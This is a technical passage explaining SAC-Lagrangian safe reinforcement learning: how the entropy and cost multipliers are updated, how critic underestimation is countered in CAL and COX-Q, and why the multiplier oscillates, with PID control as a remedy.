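They solve this backwards from the last step. There the expected reward is linear in the action probabilities and the entropy is concave, so the duality gap is zero, and the problem is equivalent to maximising reward plus a multiplier times entropy. That multiplier has exactly the role of a temperature. The same argument then applies to the step before, and so on back to the start. In theory each time step has its own α, but the practical algorithm uses a single one and trains it on

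$$J(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - \alpha\bar{\mathcal{H}}\big] .$$

The slope of this loss is the policy's current entropy minus ℋ̄, so downhill steps produce SAC's automatic adjustment of α.

SAC-Lagrangian adds the cost constraint and its own multiplier, so the full problem has one maximisation and two minimisations:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\alpha\ge0,\;\lambda\ge0}\; J_r(\pi) + \alpha\big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \bar{\mathcal{H}}\big) - \lambda\big(J_c(\pi) - d'\big) .$$

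Here J_r(π) and J_c(π) are the policy's expected discounted return and cost. The two brackets have opposite signs because entropy has a lower bound and cost has an upper bound. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025), which limits how far a policy may differ from an expert's behaviour, calls updating both multipliers simultaneously "Double Dual Gradient Descent".

The minimum entropy can be negative, because a continuous distribution has negative entropy when it is narrow enough. FSRL sets the minimum to minus the number of action dimensions, which is −2 for the Point robot and −12 for Doggo. An entropy of −1 per dimension corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.09, on a control that runs from −1 to 1. The usual setting therefore requires only slight randomness in the actions, much less than fully random actions would have.

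ℋ̄ is nominally a lower bound on the policy's entropy, but in practice it behaves like a target. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) criticises SAC's tuning rule for this. The rule lowers α for as long as the entropy is above ℋ̄, so the policy loses its extra randomness and its entropy settles close to ℋ̄. Choosing ℋ̄ therefore more or less sets how random the final policy will be.

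### Updating the Lagrange multiplier

The multiplier minimises

$$J(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\lambda\,(d' - Q_c(s,a))\big] .$$

The slope of the multiplier's loss is d' minus the mean predicted cost, so a gradient descent step is the usual multiplier update, except that it uses the safety critic's mean prediction instead of the policy's true expected cost.

Suppose d' = 2.5, the safety critic predicts an average cost of 4 over the batch, and η = 0.01. Then λ rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.01 × (4 − 2.5) = 0.515. In the state with two actions, the gap in scores grows from 0.5 to 0.575, and the odds of going around rise from about 12 to 1 to about 18 to 1.

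The sign is easy to get wrong. Angulo and colleagues introduce the same expression as a loss to minimise but print it with an argmax. The printed formula would raise λ while the robot was safe and lower it while the robot was over the limit. Their description in words has the correct direction.

The order of the updates matters much less. Yang and colleagues update λ after the actor, and Angulo and colleagues update it before. With the numbers above, the only difference is whether the actor's next step uses 0.5 or 0.515. OmniSafe departs further from the loss above because it updates λ from the recorded cost of episodes instead of the safety critic. It also keeps λ at its starting value for some warm-up epochs, which gives the critics time to learn. If the starting value is low, though, the penalty does little to keep the robot away from hazards during those epochs.

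### How the two multipliers can conflict

Each multiplier responds to its own constraint, but both act through the same policy. When λ rises, the scores of safe and unsafe actions move apart, so the policy concentrates on the safe ones and its entropy falls. If the entropy falls below the minimum, α rises, which spreads the policy out again and returns some probability to the unsafe actions. This increases the cost, which raises λ again.

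In the example with two actions, this can continue forever. Suppose the state is the whole task and the minimum entropy is 0.27, which is the entropy of a choice with odds of 12 to 1. At those odds the expected cost is 1.38. If d' is 1.2, no policy satisfies both constraints, because any policy with enough entropy exceeds the cost limit. If α stayed at 0.2, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.8 would push the odds above 20,000 to 1. But α rises to 0.8, which brings the odds back to 12 to 1. The expected cost is still 1.38, so λ keeps rising and α rises with it.

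This also worsens decisions that have nothing to do with safety. If two actions in another state are equally safe but one leads to 1 more unit of reward, the policy prefers the better action by 148 to 1 at α = 0.2, but by only 3.5 to 1 at α = 0.8. So the robot drives less efficiently across open floor because of a conflict that arises near the hazards.

Both constraints can usually hold at once, but the temperature still affects the cost. With the same two actions and λ = 0.5, raising α from 0.2 to 1 lowers the odds of going around from 12:1 to 1.6:1 and raises the expected cost from 1.4 to 2.9. If d' = 2.5, this change alone pushes the policy over the limit. λ would have to rise to 0.9 to restore the original odds.

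This is why Yang and colleagues advise keeping the minimum entropy low or leaving it out. They accept that exploration is essential early on, when the agent knows nothing about its environment, but they want the policy to be able to become nearly deterministic later. In the 2023 paper they prefer a minimum to a fixed α for the same reason. A fixed α keeps rewarding randomness however random the policy already is, while a minimum requires no more randomness once the policy reaches it. If the designer sets no minimum, their algorithm keeps α fixed.

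*Optimal operation of cryogenic calorimeters through deep reinforcement learning* (2023) applied SAC to the control settings of particle detectors. In a toy version of the task, the critic learned the shape of the reward almost perfectly, but the policy still missed the peak because the entropy target forced the policy to be wider than the peak. A robot that must pass through a narrow gap between two hazard zones faces the same difficulty. The remedy was to lower the entropy target gradually during training, which keeps the early exploration and allows precision at the end. This could also suit SAC-Lagrangian, although the experiment had no cost constraint.

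There are two reasons not to overstate the conflict. First, the entropy constraint applies to an average over states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this so that the policy can be random where the best action is unclear and precise where it is obvious. A robot can therefore meet the minimum by moving more randomly on open floor and precisely near hazards, unless hazards are almost everywhere. Second, randomness during training seems to make policies more robust. Haarnoja and colleagues trained their Minitaur robot only on flat ground, but it could then walk on a slope, push through wooden blocks and step down stairs. They credit the entropy bonus for this, but did not train a version without it for comparison. The 2023 paper on the inequality constraint did compare two amounts of randomness, in simulation. Its method keeps more entropy than standard SAC and coped better with disturbances,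 but sometimes did worse without them. For a robot that must stay safe when someone bumps into it, a very low entropy minimum may therefore reduce safety.

When testing SAC, Haarnoja and colleagues use the mean action instead of sampling, which removes the policy's randomness. But the multiplier has adapted to the cost of the random policy, and the deterministic policy can have a different cost. It will often be lower because the actions no longer vary at random. It can also be higher. For example, a policy that cuts through a hazard in 4 of 7 cases and goes around it in the rest would always cut through if it could only take its most likely action. FSRL offers both modes, and its documentation lists deterministic evaluation as the default, but the code has it switched off. Anyone who compares published costs should check which mode the experimenters used.

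### One critic or two

SAC-Lagrangian is not the only way to put a learned penalty into an actor-critic method. Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), the algorithm of Tessler and colleagues, has a single critic, and trains it on the penalised reward:

$$\hat{r} = r - \lambda c, \qquad \hat{V}(s) = V_r(s) - \lambda V_c(s) .$$

V_r and V_c are the expected discounted reward and cost from state s under the policy. RCPO updates the multiplier from the measured cost of whole episodes, without using the critic.

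Tessler and colleagues chose this split to handle constraints that are not discounted sums, such as a limit on average motor torque. A critic learns by relating the value of one state to the value of the next, and an average over an episode cannot be decomposed that way. RCPO therefore trains the actor and critic on a discounted version of the cost, as a guide, and uses the real constraint only when it updates λ. Their condition for meeting the limit is that every local minimum of the discounted cost satisfies the real constraint. For torque, they point to the policy that applies none, which minimises both the discounted cost and the average.

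RCPO's weakness is that the critic's correct values depend on λ. In the earlier example with two actions, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 changes the correct penalised values from 7 and 7.5 to 4 and 7, so the advantage of going around grows from 0.5 to 3. A single critic still predicts 7 and 7.5, and it needs many updates to learn the new values because each update carries new information back by only about one step. Until then, the actor trains on the old penalty. With separate critics, the predictions of 10 and 8 for reward and 6 and 1 for cost remain correct. The algorithm multiplies the cost predictions by the new λ, so the actor's next update uses the new penalty.

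RCPO updates λ more slowly than the policy and critic so that they can keep up, but this limits how fast the algorithm can respond to a rise in cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) uses separate value estimates for reward and cost so that λ can change faster. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has several constraints and trains one critic for the reward and one for each cost. The paper explains that with a single critic, every adjustment of a multiplier would change the scale of what the critic has to learn. A separate safety critic still has to follow changes in the policy, but not changes in λ.

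Tessler and colleagues compared RCPO with a version that estimated the Lagrangian from whole episodes, without a critic for the penalty. In their grid world, a rover had to reach a goal past rocks, and shorter routes passed more of them. RCPO learned faster and more steadily both when they limited the probability of a crash to 1% and when they limited it to 50%. This is good evidence for having a critic that accounts for the cost, but it doesn't show whether one critic or two is better. The case for two rests on the argument about λ, which is strongest when λ changes quickly.

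Separate critics add at least one more network to train, and the actor loss multiplies any error in the safety critic by λ. At λ = 10, an error of 0.5 in predicted cost shifts an action's score by 5, which is more than the difference in reward between the two routes.

### Keeping λ non-negative

The simplest way to keep λ from going negative is to replace a negative result with zero, as in the pseudocode. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) is a recent example. In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues instead store a free parameter x and compute

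$$\lambda = \operatorname{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^{x}),$$

which is positive for every x. They treat α in the same way. For α, it is also common to learn log α, as FSRL does and as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes.

These choices also affect how fast λ changes. With softplus, a gradient step changes x, and λ changes by less. At λ = 0.5, the slope of softplus is 0.39, and this factor enters twice, once in the gradient and once in converting the change in x back into a change in λ. With plain gradient descent, the update that moved λ from 0.5 to 0.515 would move it only to 0.502. The effect is much stronger near zero, where the slope is roughly equal to λ. If the multiplier had fallen to 0.01 during a long safe period and the robot started hitting hazards again, the multiplier would take a very long time to recover. Optimisers that rescale their gradients, such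 as Adam, reduce this problem but do not remove it, so a step size that works for one form of the multiplier may fail for the other.

Tessler and colleagues also allow an upper bound on the multiplier, λ_max, which keeps the penalty from growing indefinitely, for instance when no policy can satisfy the constraint. But if the task needs a multiplier larger than λ_max, the agent will settle on a policy that exceeds the cost limit.

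### Dividing the actor loss by 1 + λ

OmniSafe's actor minimises a slightly different expression:

$$J_\pi = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s) - Q_r(s,a) + \lambda\,Q_c(s,a)\big] .$$

Dividing the loss by 1 + λ changes the size of the gradient but not which policy is best for a given λ. Without the division, the cost term grows in proportion to λ, so if λ rises from 0.5 to 50, the safety critic's contribution to each update grows a hundredfold. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* warns that such updates can change the policy's parameters too much at once and destabilise learning, and it introduced the division to keep the step size consistent. After the division, reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. At λ = 0.5 the weights are 0.67 and 0.33, and at λ = 50 they are 0.02 and 0.98.

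Other papers use similar solutions. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) puts the constraint on task success instead, so λ grows at the start of training, before the agent has learned the task. The paper notes that actor-critic methods are especially sensitive to large swings in values, and it reweights reward and cost to keep their combination bounded. *SoNIC* (2024), a method for robots that move among pedestrians, also divides its combined reward and cost signal by 1 + λ. FSRL enables this division by default.

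Adam, the optimiser FSRL uses, probably makes some of this rescaling of the loss redundant. It divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a λ that is large but steady should make little difference to its steps. Rescaling the loss should help most when λ changes faster than that average can adapt.

An implementation should divide the whole loss, including the entropy term, as OmniSafe does. Dividing only the two critic terms would in effect multiply the temperature by 1 + λ. In the example with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.2, the policy would behave as if α were 0.3, and the odds of going around the hazard would fall from 12 to 1 to about 5 to 1. The policy would become more random as λ rose, which would offset part of each increase in the penalty.

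## Estimating the cost and comparing it with the limit

Every multiplier update compares an estimate of the policy's cost with the limit, but in SAC-Lagrangian the two are initially in different units. The designer sets the limit d as a total for a whole episode, such as 25 unsafe steps out of 1,000. The safety critic predicts discounted cost from a state sampled from the replay buffer. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is unsafe in 2.5% of its steps has a discounted cost of about 2.5, although its episode total is 25. An implementation that compared the critic's prediction directly with 25 would keep lowering λ until the robot spent a quarter of its steps in hazard zones.

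### Converting the limit

The usual conversion assumes an even rate of cost, d/T per step. Discounting that stream from the first step gives

$$d' = \frac{d}{T}\,\big(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}\big) = \frac{d\,(1-\gamma^{T})}{(1-\gamma)\,T} .$$

For d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, d' is 2.5. The formula appears in zifanwu's *CAL* (2024), the code for *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024). Yang and colleagues mention a "reverse-discounted" limit, and the formula would turn their limit of 15 into 1.5. In their test environment with fixed hazards, SAC-Lagrangian's final policies had a mean cost of 14.3 over 300 episodes, so training with a discounted limit can bring the undiscounted cost roughly to the intended level.

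It won't always do so, because the costs may not come at an even rate. The table compares three episodes with 25 unsafe steps each, counting only costs within the episode.

| When the 25 unsafe steps occur | Discounted cost from the first state | Discounted future cost, averaged over all 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the episode | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| In the last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |
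| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |

Papers usually define the discounted constraint from the first state, which makes it depend heavily on when costs occur. The multiplier's loss averages over replayed states instead, which removes most of this dependence. A cost late in the episode raises the prediction for every state before it, with a total weight of about 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Divided by 1,000 states, that is 0.1 per unit of cost, the rate that the conversion assumes. A cost in the first step affects only one state and adds 0.001 to the average, but a cost at step 300 already has 95% of the full weight.

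The conversion therefore fails mainly when the danger comes at the start of an episode. A robot that always starts inside a hazard zone and then drives out could stay there for about 80 steps, more than three times what the designer allowed, before the average reached 2.5.

The even episode averages 2.25 instead of 2.5 because states near the end have few steps left to incur cost. zifanwu's code avoids this on Safety Gym tasks by training the safety critic as if the robot kept driving after the last step. For the speed-limited walking robots in the same paper, the code compares the limit with the discounted prediction without converting it first. Anyone who adds a task to this group has to supply a limit that is already discounted.

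Discounting also makes errors look smaller than they are. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.5 in the predicted cost corresponds to 5 unsafe steps per episode, a fifth of the limit.

### Two signals for the multiplier

Yang and colleagues update λ using the safety critic's mean prediction over replayed states, while OmniSafe uses the recorded cost of episodes. The critic's prediction is available at every gradient step, so λ can be updated before an episode ends. But any bias in the critic also biases this estimate, and some of the replayed states come from policies that the robot no longer follows.

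Suppose the critic correctly predicts a discounted cost of 5 for states near hazards and 1 for states on open floor. The current policy spends 20% of its time near hazards, so its true average is 1.8, which is under the limit of 2.5. But if earlier policies drove near hazards more often and half of the states in the buffer come from there, the batch average is 3 and λ keeps rising. The batch average can also be too low, when the robot has just started to visit a crowded area that the buffer hardly covers. Yang and colleagues use new actions from the current policy, but this doesn't correct the error because the states still come from the buffer. zifanwu's code uses the stored actions too, so the first action in each prediction also comes from an older policy.

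The recorded episode cost needs no conversion and doesn't depend on the critic, but it is noisy. A policy that costs 5 in half of the layouts and 45 in the other half has an average cost of exactly 25, which meets the limit. But about a third of the time, the mean of ten episodes will be 17 or less, or 33 or more, and λ changes in response. The recorded cost is also delayed, because an episode has to finish before its total is known. At one gradient step per environment step, the policy changes 1,000 times during a 1,000-step episode. Averaging more episodes reduces the noise but lengthens the delay.

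The two signals also have different problems at the start of training. A new safety critic typically predicts costs near zero, so an update based on it lowers λ while the robot is still often entering hazard zones. The recorded cost is high from the first episode and would raise λ immediately. This may not help, because the actor's penalty is λ times the critic's prediction, and a large λ would amplify inaccurate gradients from the untrained critic. This is a reason for OmniSafe's warm-up, during which λ stays fixed regardless of cost.

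A compromise is to measure cost over recent transitions only. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) does this in COX-Q, an algorithm built on SAC. COX-Q uses the recent average to control how far the robot's exploration departs from its policy, but updates λ using the critics' estimates.

### How the actor exploits the critic's errors

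Even a buffer of perfectly fresh data would leave a bias, which Wu and colleagues trace to the actor's preference for actions with low predicted cost. Errors that average zero over all actions don't average zero over the ones that the actor selects:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_\pi \hat{Q}_c(s,\pi(s))\big] \;\le\; \min_\pi Q_c(s,\pi(s)) .$$

The hat marks the critic's estimate, and the expectation is over its errors.

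Suppose two actions both have a true discounted cost of 3, and the critic's error on each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the actor picks the action with the lower prediction, that prediction is 2 unless both errors are positive, so it averages 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. If d' is also 2.5, λ has no tendency to rise, even though the robot's true cost corresponds to 30 unsafe steps per episode. With ten such actions, the lowest prediction averages barely above 2.

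The error spreads from state to state through the critic's targets, which include the prediction for the policy's next action. If the actor's choice lowers each of these predictions by 0.01, the underestimates accumulate to 0.99, or about ten unsafe steps per episode. Trying an underestimated action produces data that corrects the prediction, but by then the actor may favor another underestimated action. Off-policy training makes this worse because the buffer can contain few examples of the actions the current policy prefers.

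SAC's reward critics have the opposite problem, but it does less damage. Wu and colleagues point out that reward predictions can be far off and still improve the policy if they rank the actions correctly. The multiplier update depends on the actual level of the cost because it compares the cost with a fixed limit. If that limit is between 2.4 and 2.6, predicting 2.4 instead of 2.6 changes the direction in which λ moves.

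Using the recorded cost to update λ should therefore help when the critic's predictions are wrong by the same factor everywhere. If the critic predicted half of the true cost, λ would settle at twice its proper value, and the product λQ_c in the actor's loss would be right. The recorded cost can't help when the critic's predictions are poor for one kind of hazard and good for the others, since a larger λ would only make the robot more careful around the hazards that the critic already predicts well.

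Wu and colleagues checked SAC-Lagrangian for this bias on two tasks. During training, they repeatedly ran the current policy for 100 test episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's prediction. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the policies exceeded the limit.

### A deliberately high cost estimate

Their algorithm, Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (CAL), makes two changes to SAC-Lagrangian. The first is to train E safety critics instead of one, with the same architecture and the same data but different initial weights. If m(s, a) is the mean of their predictions and σ(s, a) the standard deviation, the cost estimate is

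$$\hat{Q}_c^{\mathrm{UCB}}(s,a) = m(s,a) + k\,\sigma(s,a) .$$

UCB stands for upper confidence bound, and k sets how cautious the estimate is. The critics' estimates tend to be close together where there is plenty of data and to spread out where there is little, so σ is a measure of uncertainty. CAL uses the high estimate in both the actor's loss and the multiplier update. This gives the actor an incentive to avoid actions on which the critics' estimates differ, which are the actions whose predicted cost is most likely to be too low by chance.

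Suppose four critics predict 1.8, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0 for the robot's current behaviour. Their mean is 2.4, just under the limit of 2.5, and their standard deviation is 0.45. With k = 0.5, the estimate is 2.62, which is above the limit, so λ rises. To bring the estimate down to 2.5 at the same level of disagreement, the robot would have to lower the mean to 2.28, or about 23 unsafe steps per episode instead of the 25 the designer allowed. If the mean were accurate, the robot would lose the reward from those two steps unnecessarily.

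Each critic still learns from its own target network, without the added margin. A margin in the targets would accumulate from state to state, just as an underestimate does. zifanwu's code makes an exception for the simulated humanoid, where conservative targets worked better. There, each critic's target uses the highest of several randomly chosen predictions, and k is zero.

### A penalty that reacts immediately

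The second change is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic term to the penalty. Write Q̂ for the mean of the high estimate over a batch, and b for the weight of the new term (Wu and colleagues write c, which here already means cost). The actor maximises

$$J_r - \lambda\,(\hat{Q} - d') - \frac{b}{2}\,(\hat{Q} - d')^2$$

when λ + b(Q̂ − d') is positive, and only the reward otherwise. In the actor's gradient, this amounts to replacing λ with

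$$\tilde{\lambda} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda + b\,(\hat{Q} - d')\big) .$$

With λ = 0.5, b = 10 and d' = 2.5, an estimate of 2.6 raises the effective multiplier to 1.5, and an estimate of 2.4 lowers it to zero. The ordinary update with η = 0.01 would change λ itself by only 0.001 in either case. The penalty therefore becomes strong as soon as the estimate rises above the limit and disappears soon after it falls back below, even if λ is still high from an earlier violation.

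When the estimate equals the limit, the extra term is zero and λ̃ = λ. Wu and colleagues prove that the term doesn't move the local optima if the constraint is active with a positive multiplier and standard second-order conditions hold. They also define an "energy" that combines the squared speeds at which the policy and the multiplier change, and show that it falls steadily near a local optimum if b is large enough. The proof treats training as continuous in time, so it doesn't establish how large b should be in practice, or whether the policy will get close enough to an optimum for the result to apply.

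The two changes are meant to reinforce each other. A policy that stays near one solution collects most of its data there, so the critics' predictions for that region converge. This shrinks σ and the margin kσ, which lets the policy use more of the allowed cost. Wu and colleagues observed this on Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, where the estimate began too high and approached the measured cost as the critics' disagreement shrank. On PointButton2, the harder Button task for the Point robot, the early estimate was not too high, which they attribute to how rarely costs occur there. If the critics' training data contains too few costs, their predictions can all be similar and too low, and the margin is then too small to make up for the error.

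### What the experiments show

Wu and colleagues tested CAL on Button and Push tasks from Safety Gym and on simulated walking robots with a speed constraint, using six random seeds per task. They compared it with three off-policy methods: SAC with a feedback-controlled multiplier (SAC-PIDLag), Yang and colleagues' WCSAC at its cautious setting of 0.1, and CVPO, which computes a constrained target policy and then fits the network to it. Early in training, CAL clearly outperformed all three on every task. On most tasks, it also matched the reward of the best on-policy methods with far fewer samples than their 5 million steps, although one of them, IPO, got higher reward on several Safety Gym tasks. None of the on-policy methods met the limit on every task.

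CAL had an advantage in that comparison because it took 20 gradient steps per environment step on most tasks, while the other methods usually took fewer. Wu and colleagues therefore reran the off-policy methods on Hopper and PointButton2 with 1, 10 and 20 gradient steps. More updates raised the other methods' rewards but did not help them stay within the limit. This fits the account of the bias, since extra updates on the same data also give the actor more chances to exploit the critic's errors.

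The best evidence that the high estimate helps is the test with k = 0, which removes it. CAL still averaged several critics and kept the quadratic term, but it violated the limit much more often and never settled on a safe policy on PointButton2 or CarButton1. Setting b = 0 caused severe oscillations that hurt both reward and safety. Using more critics mattered less. It generally lowered the cost, but the benefit was noticeable mainly on the harder CarButton2. The paper uses four critics for the walking robots and six for Safety Gym.

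The Safety Gym tasks are modified to train faster, so the results aren't comparable with those from the original suite. The paper and the released code also differ on several settings. For the humanoid, k is 0.5 in the paper but 0 in the code's instructions, which also recommend eight critics for walking robots. When computing the standard deviation, the code uses E − 1 in the denominator instead of the paper's E, which makes the margin about 15% larger with four critics.

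Wu and colleagues also ran CAL on a commercial advertising platform, where the policy bids for advertising slots for 47,244 advertisers. The reward is what the advertisers pay, and the constraint is that each should get a target return on its spending. The platform collected 51.2 million bidding records a week but could update the policy only once a week, so any mistake lasted a week. The table gives normalised total payments, then the rate at which the policy missed the return targets. CUP is an on-policy method.

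| Week | WCSAC | CVPO | CUP | SAC-PIDLag | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 / 30.4% | 374 / 31.7% | 433 / 31.9% | 368 / 32.3% | 656 / 30.6% |
| 2 | 96 / 25.5% | 92 / 23.4% | 117 / 22.6% | 105 / 25.8% | 373 / 23.0% |
| 3 | 0 / 22.6% | 25 / 21.4% | 59 / 20.9% | 30 / 23.1% | 209 / 18.2% |
| 4 | 26 / 22.7% | 51 / 20.5% | 96 / 19.5% | 58 / 23.1% | 226 / 17.3% |

CAL had the highest payments every week and the lowest violation rate in the last two. The size of its lead in payments is hard to judge because WCSAC's value of 0 in week 3 suggests that zero on this scale doesn't mean zero payments. If so, the ratios between methods mean little. The violation rates are easier to interpret, and even CAL missed the targets 17% of the time after four weeks. The task also differs from a robot's because every bidder starts out in violation and can comply only by earning enough, and because the constraint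 is a ratio, which required a change to the multiplier update.

### What caution costs

Adding a margin for uncertainty sacrifices reward when the critics' estimates were already accurate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, raising k generally lowered the cost, but setting it too high held back the reward. Setting b too high had a similar effect, because the heavy penalty for crossing the cautious boundary made the policy slow to expand towards the real limit. The right values also vary by task. The paper uses b = 10 for most tasks but 100 for the four-legged Ant and 1,000 for HalfCheetah and the humanoid, so CAL replaces some of the tuning of λ with tuning of b.

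Li and colleagues provide independent evidence on this trade-off. They used CAL as a baseline but reduced it to one gradient step per environment step, because they expected it to be too conservative on their tasks, where costs are rare. They trained it in a driving simulator with a cost limit close to zero and tested each method on 2,000 episodes per scenario. At an intersection without traffic lights, CAL had 23 collisions and SAC-Lagrangian had 33. At a T-junction, CAL had 36 and SAC-Lagrangian had 55, but CAL also ran out of time in 17 episodes, while SAC-Lagrangian never did. In overtaking, the two were nearly equal, with 186 collisions for CAL and 194 for SAC-Lagrangian. CAL's clearest advantage was during training at the intersection, where it caused 739 unsafe events and SAC-Lagrangian caused 1,755.

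These results favour CAL only weakly, since Li and colleagues trained each method once per scenario and differences of ten or twenty collisions could easily come from the random seed. The comparison may also understate CAL's benefit, because they describe their SAC-Lagrangian baseline as having a conservative pair of cost critics, which may already be part of CAL's remedy.

### Work on the same bias since CAL

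COX-Q, Li and colleagues' own algorithm, counters the underestimation differently. Each of its critics predicts a distribution of future costs as a list of quantiles. The algorithm pools the lists from all critics and discards the lowest values before computing the critics' targets. This has the same purpose as adding kσ, but the designer controls the caution by choosing how many values to drop.

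Li and colleagues had to change the method for navigation tasks in the style of Safety Gym, where goal rewards and costs are rare and discarding too many values held back learning. They kept every value in the pooled list and based the actor and multiplier updates on an average of the highest predicted costs. Over ten seeds on each of five tasks, the bias in COX-Q's cost predictions shrank towards zero during training, while every competing method was either too cautious or unstable. Early in training, though, COX-Q underestimated the cost too, and it exceeded the limit in both training and testing.

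COX-Q also has a safer exploration rule, which limits how much extra cost the robot may risk when it tries new actions. On the speed-limited walking robots, this rule strongly affected the safety costs incurred during training. On the navigation tasks, results were almost the same with this rule, a less careful one or none. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are rare, the main bottleneck is underestimation rather than exploration. The rule relies on the critics' cost predictions, so it offers little protection until those are roughly right.

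Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, name estimation bias as a weakness of SAC-Lagrangian, but their own method uses the plain average of its cost critics rather than a high estimate. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that k = 0 fails, because the method is cautious in other ways. It also plans ahead with a learned model of the environment, using the highest of several predictions for the cost of each step. Its discounted limit is 0.1, whereas Wu and colleagues' conversion gives 2.5 for a typical Safety Gym limit. A designer who wants almost no cost can set a very low limit instead of using a high estimate, but this doesn't help anyone who needs the robot to use an allowance of 25 steps without exceeding it.

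Li and colleagues also describe MICE, a 2025 method that stores unsafe states and adds an artificial cost around them so that the critic overestimates the danger there. MICE was designed for on-policy training, but they think it could be adapted to off-policy methods. For COX-Q, they suggest sampling informative transitions from the buffer more often, so that the critics train on more of the rare costs. Doing this in SAC-Lagrangian would require a separate, uniformly sampled batch for updating the multiplier λ, because a batch with extra hazard encounters has a higher mean predicted cost and would raise λ even if the robot's behaviour had not changed.

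## Why the multiplier oscillates and how its update is controlled

Even when the cost estimate is exact, λ may never settle at one value. Take the example with two policies again, with a limit of 25, η at 0.001 and a robot that always follows whichever policy is better for the current λ. That is A below λ = 6/35, or about 0.171, and B above it. Each update adds 0.015 to λ under A and subtracts 0.020 under B. Starting from 0.160, this happens:

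| Update | λ | Better policy | Cost | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | A | 40 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.175 | B | 5 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.155 | A | 40 | 0.170 |
| 4 | 0.170 | A | 40 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.185 | B | 5 | 0.165 |
| 6 | 0.165 | A | 40 | 0.180 |
| 7 | 0.180 | B | 5 | 0.160 |

The cycle then repeats forever. The robot follows A in four updates out of seven, the same share as in the best mixture, so its cost averages exactly 25, but no single policy in the cycle has that cost. A smaller step size doesn't help. With η = 0.0001, λ stays within 0.002 of 6/35, but the cost still jumps between 40 and 5.

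### Guarantees for the average and for the last policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an average-iterate guarantee, which applies to the run as a whole, and the cycle satisfies it. A last-iterate guarantee applies to the policy at the end of the run. The cycle has no such guarantee, because a designer who stops training after the sixth update saves policy A, whose safety cost is 15 over the limit.

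Anyone who deploys a single trained network needs last-iterate convergence. Spoor and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Ding, Wei and colleagues that aims for this by adding a regularising term to the Lagrangian. SAC's entropy bonus is also a regularising term, and it can stop the cycle in the two-policy example.

With the bonus, the robot chooses A with probability p = sigmoid((6 − 35λ)/α), and its expected cost is 5 + 35p. At the solution, p is 4/7. Raising λ by a small amount δ from there lowers the expected cost by

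$$\frac{35^2\,p(1-p)}{\alpha}\,\delta = \frac{300}{\alpha}\,\delta .$$

One update therefore multiplies the distance between λ and its solution by 1 − 300η/α. With η = 0.001 and α = 1, this factor is 0.7, so λ settles and the expected cost converges to 25. With α = 0.1, the factor is −2, so each update overshoots the solution and doubles the distance, until λ alternates between about 0.162 and 0.176 and the expected cost alternates between about 39 and 11. Reducing η to 0.0001 brings the factor back to 0.7. A designer who follows Yang and colleagues' advice to keep the entropy low may therefore also have to slow the multiplier's updates.

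### Integral control and its lag

In this example the policy responds fully to every change in λ. A real policy network takes many gradient steps to respond, and this delay also causes oscillation. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel analyse it in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, the 2020 paper that also introduced the division by 1 + λ. They treat training as a control problem in which λ is the control input and the goal is to keep the cost at a set level.

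The standard update adds η times the difference between cost and limit to λ. If λ starts at zero and stays positive, then after k updates it equals η times the sum of all past differences. Engineers call this integral control, and it tends to react late. Suppose the robot learns to drive faster and its cost rises above the limit of 25. λ keeps rising until the cost gets back to 25. The penalty is then too strong, and the cost falls well below the limit. λ now decreases, but it reaches its lowest point only when the cost has climbed back to 25, and the next overshoot begins. Both oscillate, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag on DoggoButton1, the easier Button task for the four-legged robot.

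The simplest mathematical version has one variable. Write ξ = J_c − d for the violation, and suppose that training lowers the cost at a rate proportional to how far λ is above its correct value:

$$\frac{d\xi}{dt} = -m\,(\lambda-\lambda^{*}), \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \eta\,\xi \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \frac{d^2\xi}{dt^2} = -m\eta\,\xi .$$

The last equation describes a weight on a spring without friction, which swings forever. The general equation also has a friction term that depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint. Platt and Barr showed in 1988 that the system converges to a solution that satisfies the constraint if this friction is positive in every direction, but this condition is not guaranteed to hold for a neural network.

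### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a PID controller, which combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

$$\lambda = \big(K_P\,\xi + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)_+ , \qquad I \leftarrow (I+\xi)_+ , \qquad \partial = \big(J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}}\big)_+ .$$

The subscript + means that a negative result becomes zero, and J_c^prev is the cost at the previous update. K_P, K_I and K_D are constants that the designer chooses.

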